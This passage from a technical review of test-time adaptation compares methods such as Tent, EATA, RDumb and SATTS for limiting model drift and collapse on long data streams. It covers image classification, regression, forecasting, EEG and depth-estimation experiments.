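The network's features also changed during the collapse. Niu and colleagues measured *redundancy*, how strongly features correlate with one another, and *inequity*, how confidently the classifier assigns a category to a batch's average feature vector. An average over many categories should not look like any one of them, so high inequity shows a bias. At severity 5, inequity grew faster and faster early in adaptation, while redundancy stayed steady at first and then jumped.

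Redundancy and inequity were both already higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before any update, so the starting point may matter as much as the updates. To test this, the researchers took six steps to reduce both measures before adaptation. Tent's accuracy on a stream sorted by category then rose from 2.6% to 33.5%.

LN networks also collapse if the stream is long enough. Niu and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to the 15 corruptions one after another, with the images sorted by category and no resets. Tent's accuracy was 32.5% on the first corruption, 0.3% on the second and at most 0.4% on the rest. When the parameters were reset to their source values before each corruption, accuracy averaged 47.3%. More careful methods lasted longer. DeYO, which updates only on selected images, reached 46.1% on the third corruption with the GN network, then 7.4% on the fourth and at most 0.4%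 on the remaining 11.

### What a stream of a given length can show

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a shorter stream. They adapted a WideResNet-28-10 classifier with BN to 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images at severity 5, without resets. The stream cycled through six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, so the first two, Gaussian noise and motion blur, returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Comparing accuracy between the two occurrences of the same corruption distinguishes a worse model from harder data, which a plot of accuracy over time can't do.

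Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and stayed near 86.6% on motion blur. The other two methods are weaker tests of drift. Refreshing the BN statistics carries no parameters forward, so it cannot drift, and it scored the same both times. EATA, which skips images with uncertain predictions and penalises movement away from the source parameters, behaved almost exactly like this statistics-only method in the main experiments. The statistics-only method's identical scores also suggest that the same images appeared twice, so Tent may have gained from having already adapted to them.

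A single run of 256 batches can show little more than that a method doesn't collapse quickly under those conditions. If collapse were equally likely at every batch, this run would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average time to collapse of less than about 85 batches. The risk probably grows as errors build up, which would make early batches an even poorer guide to later ones. A camera that fills one batch a minute would finish the test in just over four hours. Guha Majumdar and Saha note that they did not test longer streams, mixed severities or abrupt changes of corruption.

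Results get worse as the test stream gets longer. One corruption in ImageNet-C has 50,000 images, or about 780 batches of 64, which was enough for Tent to ruin the GN network. DeYO failed on the fourth corruption, after about 2,300 batches at that rate, so a 2,000-batch test would have missed it. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) also describes errors that accumulate over long streams until a classifier predicts only a few categories. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, a slowly moving teacher works at the usual stream lengths but does not prevent this build-up, so researchers should test methods on streams of different lengths.

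The tests of SSA were short by this standard. Adachi and colleagues made one pass over a single kind of target data. If they used MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the digit task took only 157 batches of 64. Their scores measure how a regression model performs during its first updates under an unchanging shift, not after a month of changing conditions.

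## What limits the drift?

Safeguards against drift pull the model back towards the source model, discard accumulated changes, or update it less. Nearly all tests of these safeguards used image classifiers, mostly with batch normalisation.

### Staying near the source model

The simplest anchor adds a quadratic penalty on the distance between the adapted parameters $\theta$ and the source parameters $\theta_0$:

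$$L_{\text{anchored}}=L+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

With a learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the existing displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$, then adds the movement from the proxy loss. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor is 0.9, the same factor that kept $\beta$ near 0 in the one-parameter illustration of drift. Here it applies in every direction, including those that don't affect the proxy loss.

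The anchor also limits useful changes. If the batch mean rises to 2 in the illustration, an anchor with $\lambda=1$ makes $\beta$ settle at −1 instead of −2. Half of the error then remains if a new camera caused the rise, but if the higher values were correct, the predictions are 1 too low instead of 2.

A penalty on the change since yesterday limits drift much less than a penalty on the distance from the source model. Suppose the proxy loss has a constant slope of 0.01 along some parameter, and the model fully minimises its penalised loss once a day with $\lambda=1$. With a penalty on the distance from the source model, the parameter stops 0.01 away from its source value. With a penalty on the change since yesterday, it moves another 0.01 every day and is 3.65 away after a year. This penalty only slows the drift, as a smaller learning rate would. In the illustration, a penalty of weight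 9 on the change since the last batch gives $\beta_{t+1}=(9\beta_t-\bar x_t)/10$, which is the ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.1.

The source model is a natural anchor because, as Maharana and colleagues point out, it is the version that developers validated before deployment.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, made the anchor stronger for some parameters than for others. Their method, EATA, adds the penalty

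$$R=\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

The weight $\omega_i$ estimates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the classifier's loss on source-like images is to parameter $i$. Calculating it normally requires labels. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), EATA instead uses the source model's predicted categories as labels for a small set of unlabelled images resembling the source data. It computes the weights once, before adaptation begins.

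*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such safeguards last. Its benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), fades one image corruption into another over 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. It holds the difficulty constant, so a fall in accuracy means the model has become worse. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 with BN. ETA is EATA without the anchor, and the last two columns show safeguards described below.

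| Stream | Frozen | ETA | EATA | CoTTA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn | 18.0 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 14.9 | 49.3 |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3 | 1.1 | 35.4 | 7.7 | 38.9 |
| CCC-Hard | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

The anchor lowered accuracy by two points on the shorter stream. On CCC-Medium, the adapted model collapsed without the anchor but scored twice as high as the frozen model with it.

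The anchor was less successful on a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation. EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium and 8.6% on CCC-Hard, while the frozen transformer scored 42.0% and 22.0%. A heavier penalty did not help. The distance between two sets of parameters doesn't determine how much their predictions differ, and Fisher weights estimated on source-like images may miss the parameters that matter most on corrupted ones.

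CoTTA, the method from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, relies on its random restoration of source weights instead of a distance penalty. After each update,

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta_{0,i}&\text{with probability }p,\\ \theta_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Press and colleagues used a restoration rate of 0.1% per batch, which on average multiplies every displacement by 0.999 and so works like a weak quadratic anchor. A weight goes about 1,000 batches between restorations, long enough for errors to build up, and CoTTA did worse than the frozen model on all three CCC streams.

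### Resetting the parameters

An anchor limits how far the parameters can move, while a reset limits how long errors can build up.

Resetting the model after every batch limits drift most tightly, but the model then can't learn anything from earlier batches. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, reduce this drawback by doing most of the learning before deployment. They add low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices) alongside the fixed weights of a vision transformer, and train the adapters so that a corrupted image produces internal features like those of a cleaner version of the same image. After deployment, only each adapter's *gate* changes, a single number that sets the strength of its correction.

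The ordinary vision transformers have 36 gates, and CLIP's image encoder has 24. For each batch, a few gradient steps adjust the gates from 1 to lower the entropy, the model predicts that batch, and the gates return to 1. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, with adapters trained on other kinds of corruption, the ordinary transformer's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 78.2%, while Tent scored 61.2%.

One variant needs no clean images. It further corrupts images that are already corrupted and trains the adapters to undo the added corruption. Its accuracy averaged 74.9%, but on impulse noise it cut accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%. The resets keep this kind of fault from growing but can't remove it, because it lies in the fixed adapters.

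RDumb adapts with ETA and resets the affine parameters to their source values every 1,000 batches. Press and colleagues chose this interval using four corruptions that they kept out of the main tests. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. It varies little at long intervals because ETA's accuracy peaks after about 200 batches and then falls more slowly than it rose. On a camera that fills one batch a minute, RDumb would reset every 17 hours and spend over three of them relearning.

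RDumb beat EATA on every stream in the table above. With the vision transformer, it scored 50.2% on CCC-Medium, 12 points above EATA and 8 above the frozen model. RDumb's reset interval still depends on the classifier and the loss that Press and colleagues used. The SSA digit experiment probably lasted about 157 batches, so a reset every 1,000 batches would never have happened.

### Forgetting useful changes or keeping harmful ones

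A full reset discards useful and harmful changes together. The value of the useful ones depends on whether earlier conditions return, as day and night do for an outdoor camera. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) tests a classifier on recurring conditions by repeating the same sequence of shifts 20 times. Its method, PeTTA, pulls the parameters more strongly towards the source model as they move away from it.

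PeTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 35.8% on the first visit, 34.4% on the second and 35.2% on the last. The method adapts slowly at first in exchange for stability. Remembering the earlier visits seems to have improved accuracy by about a point. On CCC, where the conditions do not simply repeat, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports 13.4% accuracy for PeTTA, compared with 16.8% for the frozen model and 37.0% for RDumb.

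Other methods try to reset only when adaptation has gone wrong. SAR, from Niu and colleagues' 2023 study of normalisation layers, keeps a moving average of the entropy loss and restores the source parameters when that average falls below a small threshold. The rule works because a collapsed classifier is extremely confident, but SAR may therefore react only after the classifier has collapsed.

Lim and colleagues look for an earlier sign. They average the classifier's raw scores over a batch, convert them to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute the concentration

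$$C_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\log\hat p_c .$$

This is the entropy with its sign reversed. With four categories, evenly spread probabilities give −1.39, while 0.97 on one category and 0.01 on each of the others gives −0.17. When $C_t$ rises above its own running average $\bar C_{t-1}$, the method resets a share of the network,

$$r_t=r_0+\lambda_r(C_t-\bar C_{t-1}),$$

starting from the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. With 15 layers and a share of 0.5, the last eight return to their source values.

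A further penalty pulls important parameters towards an average of their earlier adapted values, to recover useful knowledge that the reset erased. The average weights all steps between two resets equally instead of favouring recent ones, because parameters are most likely to be corrupted just before a reset.

This improved accuracy by a relative 44% over the best earlier method on CCC-Hard, where RDumb reaches only 9.6% with a ResNet-50. The trigger could also misfire when the stream is unbalanced, because a batch containing only one category produces concentrated predictions even if every one is correct.

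### Slowing or skipping updates

Moving-average teachers slow down the labels that a student learns from. If both copies start at the source parameters, the teacher after $n$ batches is

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\alpha^n\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha^{n-i}\theta^{\text{student}}_i .$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, the source model's share of the teacher is 37% after 1,000 batches and 0.7% after 5,000. From then on the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, so their mistakes make its labels worse, and those labels make later students worse.

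*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes never updating the teacher ($\alpha=1$). In a test on ImageNet-C using a BN ResNet-50 and only a consistency loss, the frozen model scored 18.0%. A student with a moving teacher scored 27.3% on the standard stream but 7.9% when the stream ran 20 times. A student with a fixed teacher scored 28.8% on the standard stream and 31.3% when it ran 20 times. The student can outperform its fixed teacher because the two process differently altered copies of each image, so the student learns to ignore the alterations.

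A fixed teacher also restricts learning. CoTTA scored 52.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. On the vision transformer, with the learning rate tuned using true labels, a fixed teacher raised the scores of two of four methods by about two points and lowered those of the other two by one to two. The case for a fixed teacher is therefore weaker on LN networks than on BN ones.

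Sample filters leave some images out of the update. EATA computes the entropy $E$ of each prediction and gives the image the weight

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-E}&\text{if }E<E_0,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Niu and colleagues introduced the filter after finding that confident images improved Tent more and that very uncertain ones could reduce its accuracy. With 1,000 categories, the threshold $E_0=0.4\ln1000$ is 2.76. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, and one with an entropy of 3 gets a weight of 0. A second filter drops images whose predictions are similar to the running average of earlier ones, measured by cosine similarity. This saves computation and stops one common category from dominating the updates.

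A filter can also stop adaptation almost completely. Over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, EATA differed from refreshed BN statistics by an average of 0.09 points and from Tent by 1.08. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute the smaller difference to EATA's filtering.

The cause is probably the filter's threshold. The filter rejected any image whose prediction had a cosine similarity to the running average above 0.05, the value that Press and colleagues use for 1,000 categories. When the running average is spread evenly over $C$ categories, no prediction can have a similarity below $1/\sqrt C$. That minimum is 0.03 for 1,000 categories but 0.32 for the ten in CIFAR-10, so the filter would have rejected nearly every image. In the teacher–student comparison, EATA scored 43.3% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, against 31.4% for refreshing the statistics. If the filter is too strict, a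 BN network still gains from its new statistics, but an LN network would not adapt at all.

SAR filters out uncertain images too, because they often produce large gradients. For the rest, it takes a *sharpness-aware* step. It first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss is flat, so one noisy update does less damage. Each step requires two gradient computations instead of one.

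No safeguard was best on every long stream in the teacher–student comparison, but a plain reset (RDumb) was the most dependable. With batches of 64, accuracy averaged over five streams was 36.4% for the frozen model, 46.4% with refreshed BN statistics, 17.4% for Tent, 42.7% for CoTTA, 49.6% for SAR, 50.5% for EATA and 53.3% for RDumb. With batches of ten, EATA (47.6%) was slightly ahead of RDumb (46.2%).

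### Which safeguards need class probabilities

The table shows which safeguards rely on class probabilities and what each one would need in a regression model.

| Safeguard | Uses class probabilities | In a regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, random restoration | No | Works unchanged |
| Fisher-weighted anchor (EATA) | To compute the weights | Needs weights based on the predicted number |
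| Reset after each batch or at fixed intervals | No | Works unchanged |
| Reset on low entropy (SAR) or concentrated predictions (Lim and colleagues) | Yes | Needs another trigger |
| Gates tuned by entropy | Yes | Needs another loss, such as feature alignment |
| Moving or fixed teacher | Usually | Can use the squared difference between predictions |
| Entropy and redundancy filters | Yes | No direct equivalent |
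| Sharpness-aware step | No | Works with any differentiable proxy loss |

Computing the weights as EATA does would make them all zero for squared error, because the error and its slope are both zero when the source model's own prediction serves as the label. Averaging the squared slope of the prediction, $(\partial\hat y/\partial\theta_i)^2$, over source-like inputs avoids this and needs no labels.

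Reset triggers are harder to replace. SAR resets when its loss is unusually low, but SSA's loss grows when features become constant, so a regression model could reset when the loss is unusually high. However, a run of nearly identical video frames also raises that loss, even when the model is working well.

A developer could also fall back on the frozen model's prediction. Lim and colleagues run the frozen model alongside the adapted one and strengthen their recovery penalty when the two predict different categories. For age estimation, a developer could measure the gap in years and use the frozen prediction whenever the gap exceeds a limit. This requires an extra pass through the network and also blocks large corrections. Under Gaussian noise the frozen age network was wrong by 32 years on average, so a ten-year limit would have blocked much of SSA's improvement.

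### A method built for high-dimensional regression

*Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (February 2026) combines several safeguards in SATTS, a regression method that adapts only LN parameters. The models are neural networks that replace slow physics simulations. They take a few settings as input, such as the thickness of a steel slab, and can predict up to a million numbers, such as the strain at every point. The target data come from settings outside the training range.

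The developer stores the mean of the source features, their principal directions and variances, and eight source examples with their correct outputs. Keeping labelled examples goes beyond the usual rules of TTA and may be impossible if the source data are confidential.

The algorithm chooses the eight examples for *D-optimality*, a criterion from experimental design that favours examples whose feature vectors span the largest volume. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) span only 0.1 because they are nearly the same. The algorithm rescales the main directions to equal variance and picks the example farthest from the mean. It then removes that example's direction from all the others, picks the example with the longest remainder, and repeats.

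The source statistics come from these eight examples alone in the method section, but from a larger validation set in the appendix. This matters because eight examples can vary along at most seven directions.

The SATTS alignment loss extends SSA's to many outputs. It keeps all the principal directions instead of the top $K$, and gives each direction $v_k$ a weight $\alpha_k=1+\|Wv_k\|$, where $W$ is the output layer's matrix. SSA multiplies each term of its loss by the weight. The printed SATTS formula instead multiplies the target features by it, then compares their variance with the unscaled source variance. Taken literally, the formula would alter even a model that needed no correction. For example, the loss for a direction with a weight of 1.5 and a source variance of 4 would be lowest at a target variance of about 1.8, not 4.

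The second term preserves what the model already knows:

$$L_{\text{SATTS}}=L_{\text{align}}+\lambda\,\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\|f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\|^2 .$$

This anchors the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The LN parameters can move anywhere as long as the model still predicts the eight stored examples accurately.

The third safeguard chooses the learning rate from six values between 0.0001 and 0.05 without target labels. For each value, the method estimates the target error from the stored examples, weighting each one by how much more common its features are in the target data than in the source data:

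$$\hat R=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(z_i)}{p_{\text{source}}(z_i)}\,\|f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\|^2 .$$

If two stored examples have squared errors of 1 and 4 and ratios of 0.2 and 1.8, the weighted average is 3.7 instead of 2.5. The calculation assumes covariate shift, Gaussian features, and overlap between the two sets of features. If the target features lie far from all eight examples, every ratio is close to zero, and so is the estimated error, even if the predictions are bad.

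The table gives the normalised RMSE from tests of SATTS on SIMSHIFT, a benchmark of four industrial simulations. Each score is an average over 20 adaptation runs of one pre-trained model. The last column shows the score when true target labels guide the selection.

| Simulation | Frozen | SSA | SATTS | Selected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Electric motor | 0.109 | 0.336 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
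| Sheet metal forming | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| Heatsink | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.732 |

SATTS was never worse than the frozen model, while SSA tripled the motor error. SATTS reduced the RMSE by at most 3%, and on hot rolling its gain of 0.016 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.019 between runs. Even selection with true labels would have reduced the error by no more than 6%. A version of Tent that minimised the predicted variance of the output was far worse than the frozen model on every simulation.

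Choosing the learning rate mattered more than the preservation term. With SSA's learning rate of 0.01, adding the stored examples cut the motor error from 0.336 to 0.204, still nearly twice the frozen model's. Choosing the rate with the weighted estimate reduced it to 0.109, the same as the frozen model's, while choosing it by the unweighted error on source samples gave 0.203. The motor simulation had the smallest shift, so the weighted estimate probably led to a very small rate that left the model almost unchanged.

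On EngiBench, a set of engineering design tasks, the models generate designs instead of predicting fields. SATTS lowered the average compliance of beams (lower means stiffer) from 123.7 to 118.8, but the standard deviations were 17.9 and 12.4. On heat conduction, SATTS lowered the corresponding score from 0.577 to 0.537, while SSA raised it to 0.712. The standard deviations for the SATTS comparison were about 0.5, and the target set had only 39 examples.

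The stored examples pass through the network with every batch, so a run on the hot-rolling data took 1.88 times as long as SSA. Running the six learning rates in parallel saves time but not computation. The target sets were also small. The beam task has 353 target examples, or six batches of up to 64, which is too few for slow drift to show.

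## Where has adaptation helped or hurt in experiments?

An average over many conditions can hide losses like SSA's on the motor simulation, so the most useful experiments compare the adapted model with the frozen one separately for each kind of shift.

### Mild and severe corruption

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared a frozen BN classifier with three ways of adapting it on all 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C, which combine 15 corruptions with five severity levels. The three methods were refreshing the BN statistics alone, Tent (which also updates the affine parameters) and EATA. For each version, the classifier started from its source parameters and kept its updates over 50 batches of 200 images. The average gains over the frozen model were 12.2, 13.3 and 12.3 points respectively. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

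| Severity | Frozen | Refreshed BN statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Tent gains more at high severity partly because the frozen model makes more errors there. Tent also corrects a larger share of those errors, 57% at severity 5 compared with 30% at severity 1. Its gains also vary with the kind of corruption, averaging 28 points on noise, 15 on blur and 5 on weather effects such as fog and snow.

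Tent did worse than the frozen model on six of the 75 versions, and the other two methods did worse on seven. Tent's six were the three mildest brightness changes and the mildest levels of fog, contrast and defocus blur. The frozen model was already right on at least 90% of these images. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points and refreshing the statistics alone lost 0.79, so the affine updates account for only about a third of the loss.

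These losses are much smaller than the largest gain, on the most severe impulse noise, where Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. If a camera produced only these two kinds of image and the model adapted to each separately, Tent would raise overall accuracy once the noise appeared in more than about 3% of images. If the camera almost never produced severe noise, the model would be slightly less accurate nearly all the time.

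Nguyen and colleagues tested adaptation on estimating age from corrupted UTKFace photographs. SSA, which updates only affine parameters, beat their frozen network on all 13 corruptions. Its smallest gain in $R^2$ was on elastic warping, from 0.750 to 0.803, and its largest was on impulse noise, from −3.897 to 0.241. Refreshing the BN statistics also beat the frozen network on all 13.

Activation matching, a method rebuilt for regression, did worse than the frozen network on five corruptions: elastic warping, zoom blur, low contrast, motion blur and brightness. These were the five on which the frozen network scored highest. On brightness, activation matching cut $R^2$ from 0.263 to 0.064.

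How severe a corruption is depends on the source model. Adachi and colleagues' frozen age network scored below −2.5 on low-contrast photographs, while Nguyen and colleagues' scored 0.615 on them but −2.1 on pixelated ones. Developers therefore need to measure which corruptions harm their own model. Adachi and colleagues also tested only the highest severity, so their age experiment did not cover mild conditions like those on which the CIFAR-10-C classifier lost accuracy.

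### A forecasting network under drift

Time series suit online adaptation because they change gradually and arrive in order. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted a temporal convolutional network with three blocks of 64 features and BN, which forecasts from a sliding window of recent values. They compared keeping the network frozen with refreshing the BN statistics and with updating only the affine parameters.

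The affine-only method adapts online, without future data. Each day it collects the latest 64 windows, takes five gradient steps, and then forecasts. For regression, the proxy loss is the variance of the predictions over slightly altered copies of a window, plus an optional squared distance from a moving-average teacher. The alterations include rescaling the values by up to 5% and hiding up to five time steps.

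The loss also penalises changes to the parameters since the previous day, but with a weight of only 0.001. For a parameter that has moved by 0.01, the penalty's gradient is just 0.00002, so it probably did little to limit drift.

Wu and colleagues explain why affine updates should suit gradual drift. Suppose a layer keeps its source mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a feature drifts to mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$. The layer gives its old outputs again if its scale and shift become

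$$\gamma'=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'},\qquad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'} .$$

For example, if the mean moves from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, starting with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, then changing the scale to 0.8 and the shift to −0.32 corrects for this. A feature value that was 1 becomes 1.65, and the layer maps it back to 0.8 × 1.65 − 0.32 = 1. But variance minimisation, which rewards constant outputs, doesn't move the parameters towards these values.

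Their regression test used ETTh1, hourly load and temperature readings from an electricity transformer, with forecasts 96 hours ahead. They added three artificial shifts: a gradual drift in level and scale, bursts of stronger noise, and sudden switches in the seasonal pattern. Their results table gives one method for each shift:

| Shift | Method | MAE | RMSE | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Frozen | 0.22 | 0.28 | −0.31 |
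| Noise bursts | Affine-only updates | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Seasonal switches | Refreshed BN statistics | 1.26 | 1.62 | −20.80 |

The scores in the table can't be used to tell whether adaptation helped, because no shift was scored with more than one method. The $R^2$ of −20.80 could mean that seasonal switches are very hard or that refreshing the normalisation statistics did serious damage. The evidence that affine-only updates helped under gradual drift is a plot of errors over time, where the adapted network's errors fall below the frozen network's later in the series. But all three scores in the table are below zero, so always predicting the average would have been better.

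### Predicting which way prices move

Wu and colleagues also trained the network to classify whether a price would rise or fall the next day. They used SPY and QQQ, two funds that track American share indexes, and the euro–dollar exchange rate. The training data ended in 2016 and the test data ran from 2020 to 2025. For this task, the proxy loss combined entropy with agreement between altered copies.

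The table shows the share of days on which each method predicted the right direction. The last two rows are Diebold–Mariano statistics, which divide the average difference in daily loss between two methods by its standard error. A negative value means the adapted network had the lower loss.

| | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Refreshed BN statistics | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
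| Affine-only updates | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Loss test: refreshed against frozen | −2.78 | −2.29 | +4.35 |
| Loss test: affine-only against frozen | +6.81 | +8.94 | −0.11 |

The clearest result is on QQQ, where affine-only updates cut accuracy from 0.503 to 0.463 and increased the loss. Six years contain about 1,500 trading days, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.013, and the drop on QQQ is three times that. The differences from the frozen network on SPY and the exchange rate are all smaller than one standard error.

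On SPY, affine-only updates gave the highest accuracy but a significantly higher loss than the frozen network, while refreshed statistics gave the lowest accuracy but a significantly lower loss. Overconfidence could explain this. A network that gives every direction a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693. If minimising entropy raises the probability of its predicted direction to 0.7 and it is right on 51.2% of days, the loss rises to 0.770. The accuracy scores also come from a separate run, so accuracy and loss may have been measured on different networks.

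For the exchange-rate data, Wu and colleagues interpret the statistic of +4.35 as a significant win for refreshed statistics. But by their own convention a positive value means a loss, so either the sign or their interpretation is wrong.

It is also unclear when the network adapted. According to the paper's description of the method, the network skips gradient updates when its uncertainty is high and only refreshes the BN statistics. In the description of the experiments, high uncertainty triggers the gradient updates, so the two rules would apply them on opposite days.

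Wu and colleagues recommend refreshing the BN statistics by default and adding affine updates only when validation supports them. An LN network has no batch statistics to refresh, so only the riskier affine updates are available.

### Brain signals, one segment at a time

Physiological signals differ from person to person, so a model trained on some people often does badly on a new one. Jang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, using recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 11 people in a driving simulator. They trained a small BN network on ten people to classify each three-second segment as alert or drowsy, then adapted it online to the eleventh, one segment at a time. They repeated this with each person held out once and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share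 of drowsy segments detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

The frozen network scored 67.2. Tent scored 6.5 because it processed one segment at a time and computed its BN statistics from that segment alone. When Jang and colleagues kept the source statistics fixed and updated only the affine parameters, the score rose to 75.1. A BN layer with fixed statistics adapts only through its scales and shifts, as an LN layer does, so the experiment is useful evidence about affine updates, although it concerns a classifier with an entropy-based loss.

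The affine updates made the network raise more alarms. It detected 87% of drowsy segments, up from 67%, while the share of alarms that were correct fell from 75% to 71%. This is probably a good trade-off for a drowsiness detector, but adaptation also shifted the balance of the outputs. In a regression model, a similar shift would move every prediction up or down.

The full method reached 81.7. It adds a memory of 16 recent segments and classifies each new segment by comparing its features with running averages for each class. Compared with the frozen network, scores rose for nine of the 11 people, by as much as 34 points, and fell for the other two, from 69.0 to 64.5 and from 29.5 to 28.3. The second of these two had the lowest frozen score of all, so a low frozen score doesn't guarantee that adaptation will help.

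### When data arrive faster than the model can adapt

Most of these experiments give the model the next batch only after it has finished adapting. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured what happens when batches arrive whether or not the model is ready. In its main experiment, batches of 64 ImageNet-C images arrive at a fixed rate at a ResNet-50 with BN. While the model is busy, only the newest batch stays in the queue, and any batch the model never processes counts as wrong.

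Their methods include CMF, which makes entropy-based updates and pulls the parameters back towards the source model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | A batch every 80 ms | A batch every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 39 ms | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Refreshed BN statistics | 41 ms | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
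| Tent | 97 ms | 42.9 | 34.9 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 98 ms | 48.4 | 39.2 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160 ms | 49.1 | 23.9 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 195 ms | 44.1 | 16.6 | 7.8 |

At the fastest rate, Tent was right on 40.3% of the images it processed, more than twice the frozen model's accuracy. But it processed only 41.2% of the batches, so its overall accuracy was 0.412 × 40.3% = 16.6%. To match the frozen model overall, a model that handles a share $\alpha$ of the batches must be $1/\alpha$ times as accurate on them. SAR handled 20.6% of the batches, so it could not have matched refreshed statistics even with perfect predictions.

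Sreeram and colleagues also tested a setting where late answers gradually lose value, and one where the model may use only a fixed amount of extra computing time. Without a time limit, CMF was the best method on ten of the 15 corruptions. Across 240 evaluations with time limits, it was the best method in only 29 and worse than the frozen model in 79.

With a fixed budget of one second of extra computing time, most gradient-based methods adapted to fewer than 20 batches before stopping. Their accuracy then fell to 0.1%, because they had discarded the source BN statistics and the new averages covered too few images. When ETA kept the source statistics, its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 0.5% to 22.7%.

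A vision transformer with LN did not have this problem. Given 2.5 extra seconds, the methods adapted to between 6 and 23 batches. Once adaptation stopped, the models averaged 53% to 59%, compared with 55.5% for the source model. An operator can therefore stop adapting an LN network early at little risk.

Adapting the transformer for longer had mixed results. With no time limit, Tent raised its average accuracy from 55.5% to 60.0% and helped on 13 of 15 corruptions. Accuracy fell by two points on snow and from 65.7% to 2.4% on fog. When batches arrived as fast as the frozen transformer could process them, Tent scored 27.0%.

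The best method at that rate was NEO, at 59.2%. It leaves the network's parameters alone and subtracts a running mean from its final features, which takes almost no time. In a regression network with a linear output layer, the same operation would give

$$\hat y=w\cdot(z-m)+b=(w\cdot z+b)-w\cdot m ,$$

where $m$ is the running mean. This adds the same correction to every prediction in a batch. It could remove a constant bias, but it could not restore a lost spread or reorder the predictions.

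### Depth from driving video

Updating on fewer inputs also saves time. Upadhyay tried this on depth estimation with MonoDepth2, a network trained on the real driving videos in KITTI. The test videos came from a simulator and showed night, fog and rain. The measure is the average error as a share of the true distance.

This method trains the whole encoder, the depth decoder and the extra reconstruction branch, rather than only the normalisation layers. Part of its proxy loss uses the estimated depths and the camera's movement to reconstruct each frame from a neighbouring one, then compares the result with the real frame. Wrong depths usually make this reconstruction worse, so the loss is more closely tied to the true error than a loss based on agreement between altered copies of an input. The network adapts online, training on each frame before it predicts that frame's depths.

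| Condition | Frozen | Adapted | Fine-tuned on that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Fog | 0.301 | 0.233 | 0.203 |
| Rain | 0.281 | 0.228 | 0.197 |

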